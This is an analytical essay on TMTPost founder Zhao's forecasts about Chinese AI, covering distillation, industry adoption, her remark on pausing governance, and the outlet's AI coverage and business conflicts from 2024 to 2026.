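Inkling's use of Kimi is a small case of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The larger dispute is over Chinese distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It is unclear how much of China's progress depends on it.

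The dispute bears on Zhao's first point. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, part of their models' test scores reflects ability taken from other models, and the small gap shows how well they can follow when they have leading models to learn from. American companies could then widen the gap again by releasing less or guarding their models better. Together with Tang's warning about closed research, this is the strongest argument in Zhao's favor.

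The best argument against Zhao is that Chinese companies now produce work that others want to copy. Thinking Machines, for example, learned from both DeepSeek and Moonshot. A company can also distil a rival's model and still invent a better design, so copying doesn't prove that it can't create. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a sign that China is no longer merely catching up. That claim is expected from a state newspaper, but Inkling's use of Chinese work supports it. Zhao was right that copying quickly proves little about the ability to create, but she was probably too pessimistic about how long Chinese companies would take to acquire that ability.

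### How quickly industries would change

The fifth misconception Zhao described was the hope that 2024 would bring an explosion of AI across Chinese industry. She argued that if a factory or hospital needs a system that works 90% of the time, one that works 89% of the time won't spread quickly, however impressive it looks. She compared Nvidia to Cisco, which sold networking equipment before most of today's internet companies existed, and inferred that the great AI applications would also come later. Until then she expected mainly tools for search, text, images and video. She thought a start-up that built its product too early risked seeing the next large model make it obsolete. The founder of Pika, a video-generation company, had told Zhao that she worried more about OpenAI than about her direct competitor.

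The threshold explains slow adoption where errors have serious consequences. It works less well for an industry as a whole, since a hospital that can't trust a model's diagnosis may still use the model to draft letters. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding points to regulatory obstacles and China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies as other reasons to expect delay.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) credits China with a lead in physical AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the world. But in October a claim spread on Chinese social media that 55% of the country's tokens, the small units of data that models process, went into making short dramas. The claim gave rise to a slogan that Americans use AI for work and the Chinese use it for melodrama. *中美AI，输赢难道取决于短剧？* (降噪NoNoise, 2026), an outside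 contribution to TMTPost, asks whether that slogan is the whole truth. The 55% figure came from a social media post and may be wrong, but if it is roughly right, it fits Zhao's forecast that content tools would come first.

By March 2025 she sounded less patient. In Barcelona she described a car factory where output per worker rose 4.6 times after it introduced edge AI into 287 production steps, and she called the change a revolution. The two speeches don't strictly contradict each other. Her 2024 warning was mostly about large models, and some of the edge systems she described in Barcelona are tiny programs built for one task, though she doesn't draw that distinction herself.

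### "Taking a break" from governance

Near the end of the speech, Zhao says China should not hold itself back, whatever the Americans do, and should innovate more actively, even if this means "taking a break in AI governance, norms, and ethical frameworks". The Chinese original does not appear to be publicly available, and the English translation is not reliable enough to settle what she meant. For example, it refers to the bottleneck "faced by the US" when her argument is plainly about "us", the Chinese.

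Read literally, her words were a proposal to suspend work on rules and ethics so that developers could move faster. The phrase "even if it means" supports this reading because it introduces a drawback. But a translator may have mishandled the Chinese word 突破, which can mean a breakthrough. In that case, she was calling for new ideas in governance, almost the opposite of a pause. The word can also mean breaking through a limit, so she may have meant that China should be willing to go beyond its existing rules. The literal reading fits the English sentence best, but it would be unfair to treat it as her settled position.

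Her later remarks are more cautious. At Stanford in September 2025, she said that innovation and social responsibility had to advance together (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Innovation and Responsibility Must Move Forward Together*). Three months later, she asked Hinton which safeguards he found credible, whether government control of AI was dangerous, and how China and the United States could cooperate. Her questions show an interest in safety but not what she would do about it. She may have changed her mind after 2024, or chosen different words for an international audience.

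Even on the literal reading, it is unclear which rules she wanted to pause. Relaxing the political controls on chatbots' answers would be very different from dropping tests for dangerous abilities. She also doesn't explain how a pause would help. In the speech she identifies chips, data and a lack of original research as obstacles, but not regulation.

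## The AGI channel and coverage after DeepSeek, 2024 to 2026

In a May 2024 speech, Zhao told her fellow alumni that China needed patience and original research, and ended by promoting a new TMTPost product called AGI. It would collect AI news from around the world and explain it to companies and individual readers, mainly through in-depth analysis. The name can be confusing because the channel covers almost anything to do with AI, while AGI normally means artificial general intelligence, the sense Zhao had used earlier in the speech when describing OpenAI's goal.

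### What the channel carries

Much of the news comes from a morning briefing called Edge AI Daily. The edition of 17 September 2026, TMTPost's *Edge AI Daily 早报（9月17日）*, opens with the Federal Reserve's decision the day before to raise interest rates. It then covers Google letting AI agents control household devices, Meta's borrowing, a proposed European ban on social media for children under 13, and OpenAI's valuation. Each story is three dense paragraphs long and usually ends with some interpretation.

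Publishing this quickly lets errors through. According to the briefing, the five biggest cloud companies have about $700 billion in long-term debt, and each quarter-point rise in rates adds $1.75 billion a year to their interest bills. That would be true only if all the debt were repriced at once, but fixed-rate bonds keep their old rate until they mature. The headlines link to longer articles whose web addresses contain "agent" and "ai-article", which suggests that software wrote them or helped to.

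The same edition covers safety more than the 2023 staff articles did. It reports that the heads of several AI laboratories had called for slower development, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thought alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) was becoming a competitive advantage. It concludes that alignment is the only safety barrier for open models, but doesn't mention that users can remove it.

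Outside contributors supply longer pieces. On 1 November 2026 a contributor called 反应堆Reactor summarised an interview with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari worries less about violent robots than about AI running banks, courts and government offices by rules that no person can understand. He says people would then be like cattle, whose lives depend on a financial system they can't understand. He wants developers held legally responsible for what their systems do, a ban on AI posing as human, and limits on AI that improves itself without supervision. The contributor retells this approvingly and quotes nobody who disagrees. Zhao announced the channel in the same speech in which she spoke of "taking a break" from governance, but it now publishes arguments for strict rules.

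It is often hard to tell whether an article is outside opinion or TMTPost's own publicity. The Harari article carries a notice that the author authorised publication and TMTPost edited the text. The same notice appears under a promotion for TMTPost's ITValue Summit, posted in the channel on 11 September 2026, and under the timetable for T-EDGE that December, so readers can't use it to tell the two apart.

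### Kai-Fu Lee before DeepSeek

Zhao interviewed Kai-Fu Lee at TMTPost's T-EDGE event on 7 December 2024. Sun (2024) published the conversation in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*. Lee predicted that 2025 would be the year of applications because the cost of inference, or running a finished model, was falling about tenfold a year.

He thought that making models ever larger was bringing smaller gains because the supply of human text grows slowly and chips in very large clusters spend more and more of their time passing data to one another. He said two chips might do the work of 1.95, but going from 100,000 chips to 200,000 might add very little. He advised Chinese start-ups to avoid overambitious AGI experiments and pursue "effective innovation".

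Lee was also promoting his company, 01.AI, which he said made models faster by storing results instead of calculating them again. To show why speed mattered, he imagined a rival's model that answered in 3 seconds and one from 01.AI that answered in 0.3. If reasoning made both 20 times slower, users would wait a minute for the first and six seconds for the second. His example gave 01.AI a tenfold advantage, but elsewhere in the interview he said storage might triple a model's speed.

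Zhao asked some good questions, pointing out that few consumer products apart from ChatGPT had taken off and that American business software was already making money from AI, which she called a weakness for China. But when Lee said that 01.AI's Yi-Lightning and other Chinese models were level with the best American ones, she moved on to open models without asking for evidence. Lee replied that most companies would do better to work with a model developer than to adapt an open model themselves.

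### What DeepSeek-R1 changed

About six weeks later DeepSeek released R1, an open model that made Lee's preference for closed models look less sound. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training method.

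DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had for ChatGPT, but on mathematics and coding exercises, where a program can check the answers and supply the reward. After many rounds, the model works at greater length and corrects some of its own mistakes, without people having to write out a solution to every problem. DeepSeek still used some prepared examples for the final version of R1.

That March, CJR, the American journalism review, wrote that R1 matched recent OpenAI models at a fraction of the cost and hardware. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the magazine Rest of World, agreed that R1 challenged the belief that better AI always needs more chips. But she pointed out to CJR that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips early and built on American research that had used many chips.

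### The column of 31 January 2025

TMTPost published a similar argument at the height of the excitement, in *DeepSeek Falls Short of Shaking the De Facto U.S.-China AI Landscape* (Sun, 2025). Sun posted the column but evidently didn't write it. Its author mentions 40 years of work in Silicon Valley and a book called *Dark Knowledge*, so he is almost certainly Wang Weijia, a Chinese investor in Silicon Valley who wrote a book of that name.

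Wang compares research to prospecting for gold. Many teams search the same mountains, and luck partly determines which one finds gold. China has enough engineers and enough contact with the West that one of its teams was likely to find something. He praises DeepSeek for sharing its discovery and ranks its contribution third since ChatGPT, after ChatGPT itself and OpenAI's work on reasoning. But he thinks the overall position is unchanged, because China remains far behind in chips and most major advances in algorithms since 2012 came from the United States. He puts DeepSeek's share of those advances at about 5%.

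The point about chips is sound, since a better training method doesn't give China a chip factory. The point about algorithms is weaker. Wang gives no basis for the 5%, and the first breakthrough on his American list, the image-recognition network AlexNet, came from the University of Toronto. He also says that DeepSeek cut the cost of reasoning by a factor of 100 and, further on, that it charged a thirtieth of OpenAI's price. More fundamentally, one company's releases would barely change a tally of a decade's inventions, so the tally can't show whether the balance had begun to shift.

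Wang was more convincing about demand. Nvidia's shares had fallen because investors thought efficient models would need fewer chips. He answered with the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. He said that hardly anyone would use an AI agent that charged 10,000 yuan to plan a trip to Brazil, but people would use it without hesitation at 100 yuan. Later events fit his argument. By September 2026, according to Edge AI Daily, Meta expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on AI that year, and in November DeepSeek had to ration its chatbot.

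Wang's account of Soviet history also gives Zhao's case for openness little support. Wang argues that the Soviet Union could launch Sputnik because it had earlier learned from American technology, and that it declined once it closed itself off. But Sputnik flew in 1957, well into the Cold War, and the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit four years later, so if isolation caused the decline, it did so slowly.

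Like Zhao's 2024 speech, the column gives a low estimate of China's originality. But neither the column nor her passing remark about DeepSeek in Hong Kong that April is evidence of her own reaction.

### Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot after 2024

TMTPost's later articles show some of the companies from the hundred-model war in a stronger position. Earlier articles covered funding rounds and attempts to match OpenAI's products, but the July 2026 article about Inkling, for example, used Moonshot's and Zhipu's models as the standard for an American start-up to meet. That judgement, however, was an outside writer's.

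AsianFin's *Ant Digital Unveils Financial AI Model* (2025) credits Alibaba's Qwen3 model to Ant, Alibaba's affiliate, an error that matters in a report about who is ahead. AsianFin is a byline that TMTPost's English site also uses. The article says Ant's financial model was developed from Qwen3, which it calls Ant's own proprietary technology, but Qwen3 is an open model from Alibaba.

### TMTPost as an AI business

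Before it launched the channel, TMTPost had its own image and video tools and was testing a financial model. Zhao described them at an internet audiovisual conference in March 2024 and also mentioned a second model, for technology stocks. TMTPost reported her admission that the two models needed improvement but gave no test results. It also did not explain whether "self-developed" meant that it had trained a model from scratch or adapted someone else's.

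NextFin.AI, a separate venture, launched at Stanford University in September 2025, according to *Innovation and Responsibility Must Move Forward Together, Says NextFin CEO* (zhangxinyue, 2025). It offers AI agents that gather financial news and analyse data, and Zhao said each user could assemble a personal team of reporters and analysts. She is its founder and chief executive, and it holds conferences with TMTPost. It is unclear whether TMTPost owns any of NextFin.AI, or whether NextFin.AI uses the financial model from 2024.

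Zhao has ambitious plans for this kind of journalism. At the same summit, she argued that AI could check facts faster than any human team and help restore trust in the media. *AI Offers Solution for the Media Industry Despite Risks* (zhangxinyue, 2025) quotes her as saying that AI could match the depth of Bloomberg's reporting with 10% of its workforce, "not by replacing people" but by making them more efficient. Those two claims are hard to reconcile unless the other 90% found other work to do. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, who sat on the same panel, wanted publishers to tell readers exactly where and how they use AI, which TMTPost could start doing with Edge AI Daily.

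These businesses give TMTPost reasons to cover the industry favorably. Its products will sell better if readers believe that AI is useful and reliable. The report on the launch repeats as fact the claim that NextFin.AI is the world's first AI agent platform for financial news and data analysis, without comparing it with other products. In August 2026 the AGI channel also ran TMTPost's *26岁离开10亿私募，一个交易天才与他的AI Trading创业*, an interview with the founder of an AI trading start-up, whom the headline calls a genius. His company works in a field close to NextFin.AI's, so it could be a competitor, partner or customer.

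Conferences add another pressure. Zhou told CJR that Chinese technology founders tend to avoid publicity and are especially nervous about foreign reporters, so a Chinese outlet that can bring them on stage has valuable access to protect. Some founders also help shape the programme. According to *我们把2026 T-EDGE创新大会所有的议程蒸馏成这26个问题*, TMTPost's preview of the conference in 26 questions, TMTPost planned the logistics panel for December 2026 with the logistics company G7, whose founder was also a speaker. The ITValue promotion advertised a session organised with the computing company xFusion and, in the same sentence, praised it as a "dark horse".

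None of this proves that TMTPost softened a story, and it did publish some criticism. The T-EDGE preview included a consultant's view that most makers of humanoid robots had found no real business among consumers. The ITValue promotion repeated a complaint that the same model's performance could vary four- or fivefold between the Chinese services that host it. But the consultant criticised a whole industry, and the complaint came from an unnamed executive about unnamed companies. Criticism of a named sponsor would be stronger evidence of independence.

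### Two paths, December 2026

TMTPost and NextFin.AI organised the Stanford session of T-EDGE 2026 on 5 December, according to TMTPost's *2026 T-EDGE创新大会｜硅谷专场* (2026), and the Beijing sessions followed on 7 and 8 December. TMTPost's announcement pitched the Stanford session to investors as an early look at where money and technology would go in 2027. The speakers there included Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google X, and Steve Jurvetson, an early investor in Tesla and SpaceX. The Beijing sessions had more people from companies applying AI, such as a maker of driverless delivery vehicles, along with an executive from Ant and the product head of Qoder, Alibaba's coding tool.

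On the morning of 7 December, Beijing time, Zhao joined the Beijing audience by video and summarised what she had heard in California. TMTPost's report attributes most of her summary to others. Several investors regarded bubbles as normal for Silicon Valley. Thrun and others expected physical AI to be the next trillion-dollar field. Both groups had something to gain, since investors do well while a bubble lasts and Thrun was working on a robotics start-up.

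She then described two paths in the AI race. One is to keep making breakthroughs at the frontier, which depends on staying ahead technically and attracting the best researchers. The other is to turn AI into products and get more people to use them. In this account, the United States is stronger on the first and China on the second. Each country's path shapes its approach to governance, and international exchange should look for common ground between them. The report introduces the account with 被认为 ("is thought to"), so Zhao was passing on a view from the conference, though some of the wording may be her own. The report doesn't name the speaker who held that view.

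The idea has some basis. The first country to build the most capable systems has to decide how to test them before anyone knows what they can do. A country focused on widespread use will worry more about chatbots' output to the public, and China's 2023 rules concentrated on public services. But the two paths overlap. OpenAI, the obvious example of the first, had more than a billion active users by Edge AI Daily's count, while Chinese companies were releasing near-frontier models for anyone to download. Releasing a powerful model this way also spreads its dangers, because no government can recall the copies.

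Zhao's summary also leaves out Europe, describing only two sides, both trying to win. Anu Bradford, a Columbia University law professor who was due to speak on governance at Stanford, describes three approaches in her book *Digital Empires*: an American one led by markets, a Chinese one led by the state and a European one based on rights. The T-EDGE timetable had also listed a debate between firm legislation, market flexibility and a pragmatic approach that puts industry first.
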